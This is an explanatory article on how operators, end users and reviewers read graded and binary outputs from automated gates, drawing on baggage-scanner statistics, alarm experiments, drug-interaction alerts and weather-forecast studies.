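# How people read uncertain and qualified outputs from automated gates and oversight systems

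## How an automated gate turns a score into a pass, a block or a warning

An automated gate decides what happens to an item before it reaches a person or takes effect. Airports use gates to screen luggage, hospitals to screen prescriptions, social networks to screen posts, and AI companies to screen their models' answers and, lately, their models' actions. All of these gates make mistakes. A gate combines measurements into a score, and its builders must choose what to show other people: a bare pass or block, a number, a coloured warning, a trimmed version of the item, or a handover to a human. The choice matters because people act on the output and don't always read uncertain outputs the way designers expect. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on this for decades, and researchers in medicine, computer security, forecasting and AI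 have added their own.

### One scanner, one score

A baggage scanner is a good first example because it works simply and the terms used for other gates also apply to it. *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) describes the machines that US airports installed to screen checked bags after the attacks of September 2001. An X-ray tube circles the bag about twice a second, a computer reconstructs cross-sections from the readings, and a program identifies separate objects and estimates the density and mass of each. Some machines take readings at two X-ray energies and can also estimate atomic number. The program compares these values with those of known explosives. If an object's values fall within the range for explosives and there is enough of the material, the scanner raises an alarm. Otherwise, the bag goes on to the aircraft.

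The scanner measures density and doesn't identify explosives directly, so a harmless object as dense as an explosive sets it off.

The National Research Council's *Threat-Decision Paradigm* (1998) simplifies the problem by supposing that the scanner combines all its readings into one number, the score. Many harmless bags will produce a hump-shaped spread of scores, and many bags with explosives inside will produce a second hump at higher scores. Both humps are wide enough to overlap because X-ray noise, streaks from metal objects, badly placed bags and the variety of clothes, food and hairdryers all affect the readings. The threshold is the score at which the output changes from silence to alarm. Wherever the engineers set it within the overlap, some harmless bags will score above it and some dangerous ones below.

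That leaves four possible outcomes. A dangerous bag that sets off the alarm is a hit, and one that doesn't is a miss. A harmless bag that sets off the alarm is a false alarm, and one that doesn't is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of dangerous bags that set off the alarm, hits / (hits + misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that set it off, false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections).

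These terms come from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, which also has a measure for how far apart the two humps stand. It is called sensitivity, with the symbol d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If both humps are bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their peaks, and moving the threshold does not change it. A gate with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. A gate that flags 95% of dangerous bags and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1.64 − (−1.64), or about 3.3, which is very good.

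Real scanners fall short of that. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, give hit rates of 75% to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6% to 20% for modern cabin-bag scanners. If the high hit rates go with the high false-alarm rates, as expected, d′ is a little over 2 at both ends of the range. The scanners would then differ mostly in where their makers set the threshold, and hardly at all in how well they distinguish dangerous bags from harmless ones.

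### Why most alarms are false

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that flags 95% of the bags that hold a threat and passes 95% of those that don't. One bag in a hundred holds a threat, so the base rate is 1%. If the alarm goes off, how likely is it that the bag holds a threat?

The tempting answer is 95%. The right one is 16%.

Take 10,000 bags. A hundred are dangerous, and the scanner flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, and the scanner flags 5% of those too, which makes 495. The officers therefore face 590 alarms, of which 95 are real. Bayes' rule, the formula for turning a conditional probability around, gives the same result:

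P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The share of flagged items that are harmful is the positive predictive value (PPV). The share of unflagged items that are harmless is the negative predictive value (NPV). In the example, the scanner doesn't flag 9,410 bags, and 9,405 of them are harmless, so the NPV is 99.95%. An alarm raises the chance of a threat from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6, which means that about five out of six alarms are still false.

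Accuracy, the share of all bags that the scanner gets right, does not show this. The scanner in the example is 95% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested professional screeners with a simulated scanner that had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, with explosives in 4.2% of the images. The scanner was right 90% of the time, which counts as reliable in this literature, yet by the arithmetic above only about 27% of its alarms were true. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, another experiment with airport screeners, therefore favours d′ and PPV over accuracy alone for describing a scanner.

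At a real checkpoint the base rate is far below 1%. With the same 95% figures and one bomb per million bags, about one alarm in 53,000 would be true. According to the 2022 study, airports raise the apparent rate to between 2% and 4% by adding stored images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and by sending people through with dummy weapons, so officers' sense of how often threats turn up comes partly from these tests.

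The hit rate and the PPV are easy to confuse, even for specialists, because each sounds like the chance that the scanner is right about a threat. *Adaptive Target Recognition* (2018), a paper on software for baggage scanners, gives the correct hit-rate formula for the probability of detection but then explains it as "the probability that the detected object is a threat", which is the PPV.

The distinction also limits what certification can show. According to Martz and Crawford, US testers run two sets of bags through a new scanner, one with a threat in every bag and one with no threats, to measure its hit rate and false-alarm rate. They can't get a PPV from these tests because they choose the mix of dangerous and harmless bags themselves. The test bags also lack fragile, perishable and valuable items, so even the false-alarm rate may not hold in airports. The National Academies reported that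 one scanner of the 1990s, the CTX-5000 SP, raised far more false alarms in airports than in certification.

### Moving the threshold

The engineers don't have to stay at 95% and 5%. The table uses the scanner from the airport example, with the same d′ of 3.3 and the same 100 dangerous bags in 10,000, and changes only the threshold. The figures assume bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Dangerous bags missed (of 100) | Harmless bags flagged (of 9,900) | PPV | NPV |
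|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17 | 99 | 46% | 99.8% |
| As in the example | 5 | 495 | 16% | 99.95% |
| Low | 1 | 1,980 | 5% | 99.99% |

Catching four of the last five dangerous bags requires nearly 1,500 extra searches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the burden of a search compares with the harm from a bomb on an aircraft, which can't be settled by statistics alone. Engineers call the full set of such trade-offs the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the gate along its curve, but moving it to a higher curve requires better measurements or software.

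Designers mostly set the threshold low, because they fear misses more than false alarms. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did this for checked bags and got many false alarms, according to the National Academies' *Engineering Aviation Security Environments*.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, varied the balance between misses and false alarms across two experiments with student pilots, who had to keep a simulated aircraft steady while an imperfect alert warned them of traffic on a collision course. In the first experiment, the threshold was neutral, and the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and went off for 10 of 34 harmless passes. In the second, the threshold was lower, and the alert missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. Both alerts made 20 errors in 80 cases and had nearly the same d′ (1.3 and 1.4). But the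 PPV fell from 78% to 72% and the NPV rose from 71% to 82%, so a pilot had reason to treat the two alerts differently.

A person who checks a gate's alarms acts as a second threshold. In tests of the CTX-5000 SP at San Francisco airport, the scanner alone reached 102% of an undisclosed reference detection rate and 150% of an undisclosed reference false-alarm rate. With an operator checking its alarms, the figures were 89% and 5%. The operators cleared 29 of every 30 false alarms but also dismissed about one in eight correct detections. The detection figures come from a sample of only 131, so the exact size of that loss is uncertain, but its direction makes sense because someone who can only cancel alarms can't add detections.

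### From score to probability

A gate has to convert its raw score into a probability before it can print "80% likely", because a score such as an object's density in grams per cubic centimetre doesn't give the odds of a bomb by itself. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. If the gate is well calibrated, about 80% of all the bags it marks 80% will hold a threat.

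A gate can have good calibration without good sensitivity, or the reverse. One that marked every bag in the airport example "1%" would have perfect calibration and a d′ of zero. Another could rank the bags very well while every percentage it printed was too high. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If engineers calibrate a gate on test bags, half of which hold threats, and then install it where hardly any bags do, its percentages will be much too high even though its d′ hasn't changed.

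### Who reads the output, and what they do with it

Three kinds of people receive a gate's output. An operator must act on it, often within seconds, like the officer who opens a bag or lets it through. An end user receives the item or has to go without it, like the passenger who loses a penknife at security or the person whose question a chatbot declines. A reviewer, such as a certifier or auditor, checks the gate itself.

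Operators and reviewers need different numbers. An operator judging one bag needs the PPV and NPV, while a reviewer needs hit and false-alarm rates over thousands of items. The TSA uses these rates in its requirements, setting a minimum hit rate for each category of explosive, a higher minimum for the average, and a ceiling on false alarms. The requirements don't cover the people who clear the machine's alarms, which looks like a large omission given the San Francisco case. Outside official testing, reviewers may have little evidence to use. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) notes that independent checks of vendors' claims have been difficult. The end user typically sees a single outcome and no rates.

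An operator's response has two parts, which Meyer named compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means taking the action an alert calls for, as when the light goes red and the officer searches the bag. Reliance means taking no precaution because no alert came, as when the light stays off and the officer lets the bag through without checking it further. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV, because the value of an alarm doesn't determine the value of its absence. In practice, operators don't keep the two so separate, and false alarms can reduce both.

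Some gates don't let operators choose how much to rely on them. Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reported that software on more than 50 scanners at the airport has marked prohibited items in cabin bags since January 2026, though officers still make the final decisions. Smiths Detection, which won European certification for its own detection software in April 2026, promotes "alarm-only" viewing, in which officers look only at flagged bags. SeeTrue (2026), the other developer on the July 2026 list of approved systems from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026), took part in a field assessment of a similar arrangement at Nashville in June. Officers who never see the unflagged bags can't disagree with the software about them, so the safety of clearing those bags depends entirely on the software's negative predictive value (NPV).

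### Four designs

A pass-or-block gate outputs one of two values and does not show the underlying score. A graded output shows how likely a problem is, using either a number or three or more levels. A qualified pass lets the item through with a label or in a reduced form, such as a post under a warning screen or an AI answer without its riskiest details. In a deferral, the gate makes no decision and sends the item to a person.

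Working systems mix these. The checked-bag scanner is nominally pass-or-block, but if part of a bag is too dense for the X-rays to penetrate, the machine effectively defers the decision by sending the bag straight to the inspection room. Martz and Crawford note that such "shield alarms" are the largest source of exceptions and that the TSA's specifications contain no requirement for them. Ordinary alarms go to an officer at a screen, who may clear them. Bags that the officer doesn't clear get a hand search or a test for traces of explosive, and anything still suspicious goes to a disposal team.

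### Why more information should help, and sometimes doesn't

An ideal reader does at least as well with a graded output as with a plain one. Someone who sees red, amber or nothing can treat amber as either red or nothing, which reduces the output to a two-valued alert. The reader of the graded output can therefore use every rule available to the reader of the plain one, plus several others, so the best available rule is at least as good.

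In their first experiment, Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots a three-level alert. Real conflicts made up 30 of its 37 top-level alerts (81%), 10 of its 21 middle-level alerts (48%) and 7 of the 25 cases where it gave no alert (28%). A two-level alert has to combine the middle group with one of the other two, and the pilot then cannot tell them apart.

But the argument assumes that reading takes no effort, that the reader knows what each level means and gives it the right weight, and that useless information does no harm. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, pilots responded faster to the three-level alert than to the two-level one when steering was easy, but slower when it was hard. Overall, the extra level did not help them.

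In a study by Wiczorek and colleagues, undergraduates saw a blurred grid of digits for two seconds and had to say whether it contained a 3. In some blocks of trials, a red or green cue came first. Simply copying the better cues would have given them a d′ of 3.03. With both those cues and the picture, they averaged only 2.05 in one block and 2.39 in another, because they gave the cues too little weight. The task is very different from work at a checkpoint, but the students had feedback after every trial and money at stake, so carelessness seems a poor explanation.

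Professionals can be misled too. In a 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 99 airport screeners missed more knives when the scanner drew its red frame around the wrong part of the bag, even though they knew beforehand that the frame could be misplaced. An ideal reader would have discounted the frame and kept looking.

The designs therefore differ on questions about people, which only evidence can answer. Do readers of a graded output understand what "80% likely" or an amber light means, and do they still heed the amber light after it has flagged a hundred harmless bags? When a gate defers to an officer who can see both the score and the bag, is the officer's judgement more or less accurate than the score alone? If some posts carry a warning label, what do people conclude about the posts without one? If a bag scores just under the threshold, the officer sees only "pass", and the bag contains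 a bomb, is the officer responsible, or whoever chose the threshold?

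## The case for showing how certain the system is

A pass-or-block gate shows the officer the same red light for a suitcase that scores just above the threshold and for one that scores far above it. Supporters of graded outputs think this misleads officers about individual alarms. People who work with an alarm learn roughly how often it is right on average, across borderline and near-certain cases. If most alarms are borderline, that average is low, and officers start to neglect all of them, including the few that are almost surely right. This fall in compliance after many false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect.

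A second threshold separates the cases. Suppose a binary alarm, which is either on or off, goes off 68 times and is right 29 times, a PPV of 43%. A higher threshold picks out the 16 highest scores, of which 14 are real problems, and leaves 52 lower ones, of which 15 are. The 43% was a weighted average of the two groups:

(16 × 0.88 + 52 × 0.29) / 68 ≈ 0.43

The machine still flags 68 items and is no better than before at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. But an operator who sees red for 16 of them and amber for the other 52 can act on the red items at once and spend any remaining time on the amber ones.

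### Likelihood alarm displays

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) named this kind of alert and ran the first test of it. Participants' main task was tracking, which means keeping a marker on target by hand. At the same time, they watched a display of four numbers and decided whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system used either a coloured light or a synthetic voice to show them how likely a signal was, on a four-level scale.

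The researchers concluded that automated monitoring can improve performance on both jobs, that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between them, and that the extra alarm levels don't necessarily add to the mental load. Their cautious wording is appropriate because only four people took part. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alert didn't improve the tracking, and it improved decisions about the numbers only when the tracking was hard.

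### The control-room experiments

The best-known figures come from a larger experiment, reported in Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), in which 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. In one corner of the screen, they ordered chemicals by subtracting one number from another and typing the result within 15 seconds. In another corner, an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds, and the participant could click "repair" or leave the container alone. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each wrong decision about a container, whether they had repaired a good one or passed a faulty one.

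Some participants had a binary alarm and others had a three-level system, with the same 68 alerts per 100 containers as in the example above. Half of each group had only the alert to guide them. In that half, people with the binary alarm answered about 70% of alarms. People with the three-level system answered 99% of red alarms, which had a PPV of 88%, and 31% of amber warnings, which had a PPV of 29%. They also completed more orders and reported more trust in the system.

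Wiczorek and Manzey had expected the higher trust. They argued that a false alarm looks like an error, but an amber warning only means that something might be wrong, so finding a harmless container doesn't prove the warning mistaken.

The graded group ignored more alerts overall, responding to only 47% of them. The cry-wolf effect had shifted to the amber warnings, where ignoring an alert was more often the right choice. As a rough estimate from the response rates, people with the binary alarm would have made about 27 needless repairs per 100 containers, and people with the graded system about 13. But the binary group would have ignored about 9 flagged faults, and the graded group 10 or 11. The graded system therefore prevented many needless repairs but didn't help people catch more faults.

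A follow-up study, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), confirmed this. Forty-four master's students did the same two jobs using a system with two, three or four levels (counting the green "ok" light). Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and each system flagged 68. All three systems had a d′ of 1.7. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers told them the true PPV of each alert, so ignorance of the odds can't explain how they responded to the alerts.

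| System | Alert | PPV | Alerts shown | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer again with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The systems did not differ significantly in how many faulty containers students let through or how many orders they completed. The researchers suggest that the graded systems freed no time for ordering because students with the binary alarm were already ignoring nearly half of its alarms.

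The fourth level is puzzling because it reduces the students' expected errors but wouldn't help an ideal reader. The students saw only the coloured light, so one can calculate how many errors each pattern of answers would produce on average, and the fewest errors anyone could make. With the binary alarm, the students' pattern gives about 35 errors in 68 alerts, and the best possible rule (ignoring every alarm, since most are false) gives 29. With three levels, the students' pattern gives about 22 and the best rule 17. With four levels, the students' pattern gives about 18, and the best rule still gives 17. The best rule doesn't improve because the amber light is right half the time, so following it produces as many errors on average as ignoring it.

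The students gained from it anyway, probably because it led them to drop a poor strategy. When 29% of warnings were true, they answered 23% of all warnings. This is close to probability matching, or answering alerts about as often as they tend to be true. The strategy is poor here because someone who can't tell which warnings are real does best to ignore all of them or answer all of them. When only 18% were true, the students ignored nearly every yellow light. Wiczorek and colleagues note that this made yellow equivalent to green, and concede that a binary alarm with a stricter threshold might have done just as well.

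*The more the better* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels in a separate experiment with 48 participants. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but five were no better than four.

These results depend on how the experiment awarded points. A needless repair and a missed fault lost the same number of points, so the students did best by ignoring any alert that was more likely false than true, and those who neglected the binary alarm were behaving sensibly. Most gates guard against something worse than a needless repair. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being true is worth answering. By that standard, people should answer every alert in the table, including the yellow ones, which are true 18% of the time, and answering only one in 34 of those is a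 serious mistake. A designer who adds a low level to an alarm therefore has to consider that people will probably ignore it.

### Pilots who gained nothing

Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots are a counterexample. The researchers expected a third alert level to help, since a pilot could turn to the traffic display quickly for a serious alert and keep steering through a doubtful one. In the first experiment, twelve pilots detected conflicts no more accurately with three levels than with two, and their steering error was about 7% larger. Coloured alerts, but not spoken ones, caused this extra error. In the second experiment, with twelve other pilots, the third level reduced accuracy when steering was difficult.

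Sorkin and colleagues found the opposite, since their graded alarm helped only when the tracking was hard. One study had four people and the other had twelve per experiment, which is too few for either result to outweigh the other.

The contrast with the control-room experiments is easier to explain. The students at the chemical plant saw only a light, so its colour was all the evidence they had. The pilots could watch the aircraft on a map, and in the second experiment they told conflicts from harmless passes with a d′ of 3.4, more than twice that of the alert. If readers can tell the cases apart that much better than the machine can, its degree of confidence adds little. The middle level, amber, was also odd because it marked aircraft that would pass at a distance of three or four miles. Three miles counted as a conflict and four did not, so amber picked out the cases closest to the boundary,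 where pilots had to look at the map anyway.

Wiczorek and Manzey tested the effect of such a second look. The other half of their participants could click "check" to see a picture of the container's contents, which showed for certain whether it was good (15 green marks) or faulty (16). People with the binary alarm checked 92% of alarms and repaired only 1% of the flagged containers without looking. People with the graded system also checked 92% of the amber warnings, but only 37% of the red alarms. They repaired the rest of the red-alarm containers straight away.

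Both groups now made far fewer wrong decisions, and the difference between them disappeared. The graded group still completed more orders because it spent less time on checks. So when people can verify an alert easily and completely, a graded output doesn't make them more accurate, but it can still make them faster.

Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made the evidence harder to check and found no benefit of graded alarms over binary ones. Varying the proportions of the different alert types also had no effect on performance. The lack of benefit is more awkward for supporters than the pilots' result, because saving effort is central to their argument and there is most effort to save when checks are demanding. Real checks tend to be slower and less conclusive than counting green marks.

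### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Doctors in hospitals and surgeries get many alerts that they don't need to act on, a problem that graded alerts should solve. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software compares it with the patient's other medicines and raises an alert if two of them interact. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that more than half of the older patients with at least two drugs on their list had a combination that triggered such alerts. Only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, and only about one in fifty of those that advised a change of dose. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it didn't matter for that patient. With ten unhelpful alerts for each useful one, doctors have good reason to click through them.

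One remedy is to sort alerts into tiers, so that dangerous drug combinations look different from minor ones. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that checked orders for drug interactions, only one of which used tiers. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, which cites the study, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* also cites their finding of higher compliance under tiers, and favours sorting by severity for that reason.

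The gap of 66 percentage points is large, but it is weaker evidence for graded outputs than it looks. Two hospitals differ in many ways besides their software. A rate of exactly 100% is also suspicious, because it would result if the software refused the order until the clinician changed it, and then it wouldn't show whether tiers persuade anybody. A top-tier alert also means that the harm would be grave if it happened, not that it is likely to happen to this patient. The hospital comparison therefore supports the general idea that people respond better when important alerts stand out, but it doesn't test whether they respond better when told how certain the system is.

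### Whether stated uncertainty protects trust

An amber light or a percentage might also protect a system's reputation when the system is wrong. A forecast of 35°F is wrong if the temperature falls to 30°F, but if the forecaster also gave a 20% chance of frost, the frost looks like the one-in-five case the forecast allowed for. Susan Joslyn and her doctoral student Jared LeClerc tested this with weather forecasts, and LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes the experiments in detail.

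Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night they could pay $1,000 of game money to salt the roads, or pay nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature dropped to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of frost was above $1,000/$6,000, or about 17%. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw the chance of frost as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group also saw advice on whether to salt, from a decision aid that applied the 17% rule correctly. The forecasts were off by an average of about 3°F on 60 of the 120 nights, and by twice that on the other 60.

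Among students who had the better forecasts first, those who saw the chance of frost, as a percentage or a frequency, made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature. The long-run cost of their choices exceeded that of the best possible policy by $330 a night in the temperature-only group, $223 in the percentage group and $205 in the frequency group. The probabilities also reduced the damage when the forecasts got worse. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 2.6 with percentages and 2.8 with frequencies, compared with 2.1 for the temperature alone and 2.2 for the advice.

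The probabilities raised trust, but every group still trusted the forecasts less when the errors doubled, and the probabilities did not significantly reduce that drop. Average trust was also low, even in the frequency group, where it stayed below the middle of the scale.

The order of the forecasts mattered even more. When students got the bad forecasts first, the probabilities had no significant effect on decisions or trust. These students rated the good forecasts that followed at 2.4, while students who saw the same forecasts first rated them at 2.9. LeClerc concludes that trust, once lost, could not be regained. Sixty more nights in a computer game is a short time to regain trust, but the result suggests that people won't start trusting a gate with a poor early record again merely because it starts to print percentages.

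Showing probabilities also had a drawback when the chance of frost was low but still high enough to justify salting. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. A 20% risk apparently seemed too small to act on. The few students in the percentage group who described a cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly double the break-even point. Around the threshold, the percentage group salted on 10% of the nights when it should not have, compared with 30% for the temperature-only group. But it failed to salt on 65% of the nights when it should have, compared with 51%. As at the chemical plant, people who knew the odds wasted less effort but were no better at catching the less likely dangers.

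Students mostly ignored the decision aid, although its advice was right by construction and should have solved this problem. On average they followed it for only three nights before first going against it, perhaps because nearly 60% of its recommendations to salt preceded a night without frost. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the rule behind the advice to some students in mathematical terms and to others in plain words. Neither explanation raised trust or significantly improved the long-run cost of their decisions.

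In a third experiment, LeClerc showed students the advice and the chance of frost together. They did clearly better than students shown only a temperature, and he considers the combination the best of the formats. Most of the improvement again came from fewer needless saltings. On nights when they should have salted, students shown both still failed to do so 60% of the time, compared with 55% for students shown only a temperature.

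A fourth experiment compared showing the chance of frost with changing the threshold for advice. The penalty was now $5,000, so the break-even point was 20%. A control group among the 388 students saw only the temperature. The others also received advice from decision aids with thresholds of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and some of them saw the chance of frost as well. With the threshold at 20%, adding the percentage cut the long-run cost of a student's decisions from $1,050 a night to $991, and students followed the advice more often. Raising the threshold to 30% without showing the percentage did not significantly change cost, trust or compliance. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the same outcome, that stating a probability helped but slightly reducing false alarms did not.

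The comparison was uneven, however, because raising the threshold did little to reduce false alarms. Going from 20% to 30% cut their share of the recommendations only from 64% to 60%, a difference that a student would hardly notice over 60 nights. At the 40% threshold the share was still 53%, and the aid was also failing to recommend salt on many nights that needed it. The experiment shows that displaying a percentage increases compliance more than a small cut in false alarms does. It could not compare a percentage with an alarm that is usually right, because none of the four thresholds produced one.

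## The case for a plain pass-or-block decision

Supporters of plain outputs point out that a bag is either searched or not, whatever the officer sees on the screen. Since somebody has to turn a percentage or an amber light into a yes or a no, they argue, the designer might as well do it and will probably do it better than the officer.

The mathematics backs them up to a point. Suppose a missed threat costs M, a needless search costs F, and p is the chance that the bag holds a threat. Passing the bag costs p × M on average, and searching it costs (1 − p) × F. Searching is the better choice when

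p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

The cut-off on the right-hand side is a single number. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 9% if a miss is ten times worse. With a cut-off of 50%, a bag at 60% and a bag at 95% both call for a search. If the designer has set the cut-off correctly, even an ideal reader who knows which side of it a bag falls on gains nothing from a graded output.

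Designers have some advantages in setting the threshold. They can measure error rates over thousands of test items, while an operator sees one alert at a time and may never learn how it turned out. Operators also pick poor cut-offs, as LeClerc's road-salting students did. Meyer and Sheridan conclude in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that letting users set an alarm's threshold helps only those who have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. Designers have to meet the same conditions, and they may not know how common threats are at a particular site or how burdensome a needless search is there.

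### The alarm that everyone followed

After their 2014 experiment with a simulated chemical plant, Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that a stricter binary alarm would have served students as well as the four-level alarm did. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey built and tested that binary alarm in *Do we really need more stages?* (2019).

They gave 60 students in Berlin the same two jobs and could analyse the results from 59. They reused the lenient binary alarm and the three-level and four-level systems from 2014, and added a strict binary alarm with the same d′ of 1.7. The strict alarm's threshold lay where the four-level system changed from yellow to amber, so it showed green for the least likely cases. 69% of its alarms were true.

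The researchers calculated a joint d′ from each student's final decisions to measure how well the student and the machine together told faulty containers from good ones. It was significantly higher with the strict alarm, which they had included only as a control, than with any of the other three systems. The four-level system came second and clearly beat the lenient alarm. The three-level system did not, although it had in the 2014 experiment. Students completed about the same number of orders with all four systems.

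The strict alarm's users also missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself misses more than the other systems do. Going by the 2014 counts, it lets about 7 of the 30 faulty containers through, while the other systems let through only one. Its users still did better because people ignore many of a lenient alarm's alerts. In 2014, students responded to only 38 of the lenient alarm's 68 alerts. If they chose which ones at random, they left about 13 flagged faults unrepaired. Adding the one unflagged fault makes 14, twice as many as the strict alarm missed.

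The strict alarm did best because its users followed it instead of guessing. They all had the same number of misses and the same number of needless repairs, as one would expect if they repaired every flagged container and no others. The light was the only evidence students had about a container, so they could not expect to beat the machine's d′ of 1.7, and guessing which alarms to believe could only lower their own.

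This also means they contributed nothing, since triggering the repair automatically whenever the alarm sounded would have earned the same score. A supporter of full automation could fairly ask why a person was needed.

Ten of the 14 users of the four-level system ignored most of its lowest warnings, and at least half answered nearly all of the amber ones. Many of them were therefore using it like the strict alarm, though not consistently enough to match the group that was given that alarm. The groups were small. The 2014 and 2019 papers agree on this point, but they came from the same laboratory and used the same task and nearly all the same alarm settings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

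### What a perfect user would do

The strict alarm's lead may have come partly from the students' habits and partly from where the line was placed. We can use the counts from 2014 to help separate the two by working out what an ideal user would achieve. The counts give roughly these numbers for each light of the four-level system.

| Light | Containers | Faulty | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 14 | 2 |
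| Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| Green | 32 | 1 | 31 |

Since both errors are equally bad, users do best to ignore the lenient binary alarm. All 30 faulty containers then get through, and the machine gives its users no benefit despite its respectable d′.

With three levels, the user repairs the red cases and leaves the rest, which gives 2 needless repairs and 16 misses, or 18 errors. With four levels, repairing only the red cases also gives 18 errors, as does repairing both red and amber cases (11 needless repairs and 7 misses). The strict binary alarm goes off for both red and amber cases, so following it also gives 18 errors.

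Even showing people the machine's exact score would hardly help. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold lies between the amber and red thresholds and results in about 17 errors.

So for an ideal user the strict alarm only ties with the graded systems, and it led in the experiment because of how people used the systems. The lenient alarm was bad for everyone because its threshold was wrong for those costs. According to Zirk and colleagues, researchers usually build a graded system by keeping the low threshold of a typical binary alarm and adding one or more higher ones. They then compare the graded system with the original alarm, so some of the benefit they credit to extra levels may come from a better threshold.

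### When the levels are worth having

The tie depends on every error carrying the same penalty and on the students having no evidence except the light. Changing either condition makes the extra levels useful.

We first assume that a missed fault is ten times as bad as a needless repair. The table gives the total harm per 100 containers for an ideal user, counting a needless repair as 1.

| System | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 10 |
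|---|---|---|
| Lenient binary | 30 | 49 |
| Three levels | 18 | 49 |
| Four levels | 18 | 49 |
| Strict binary | 18 | 70 |

Now the strict alarm is useless. Of the 66 containers it passes, 7 are faulty, which is just above the 9% cut-off, so its ideal user would ignore the green light and repair all 100 containers. The lenient alarm suits these costs well. The graded systems match the better binary alarm in both columns because their users can set the threshold for repair themselves.

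If the plant makes both kinds of product in equal numbers, no single alarm threshold suits both. The average cost is about 34 with a graded system, 40 with the lenient alarm and 44 with the strict one. But the graded system has this advantage only if the operator knows which containers are expensive to miss. If the machine had that information too, it could adjust its threshold for each container, and a plain alarm would be enough.

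Evidence that only the person has is harder to replace. If an operator can glance at each container, and a good container is three times as likely as a faulty one to look clean, then a clean look divides the odds of a fault by three. For a red light, the odds fall from 7 to 1 to 7 to 3, a 70% chance of a fault, so the operator should still repair the container (again assuming equal costs). For an amber light, they fall from even to 1 to 3, a 25% chance, so the operator should leave it. The strict binary alarm combines the two levels, and a clean look lowers its odds from 23 to 11 to a chance of about 41%. An operator who reasons correctly will therefore leave every clean-looking container it flags, including those that deserved a red light. With separate levels, the operator can judge how much contrary evidence should be needed to overrule the machine.

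The Berlin task is close to the best case for a plain alarm because people had only a light to go by, whereas doctors and baggage officers nearly always have some evidence of their own.

### Rare threats and reluctant designers

Students followed the strict alarm because it was usually right. Zirk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the share of people who answered nearly every alarm, rather than answering in proportion to how often alarms were right, rose from 8% to 90% as the PPV rose from 50% to 90%. A designer who wants people to obey a plain alarm therefore needs a high PPV.

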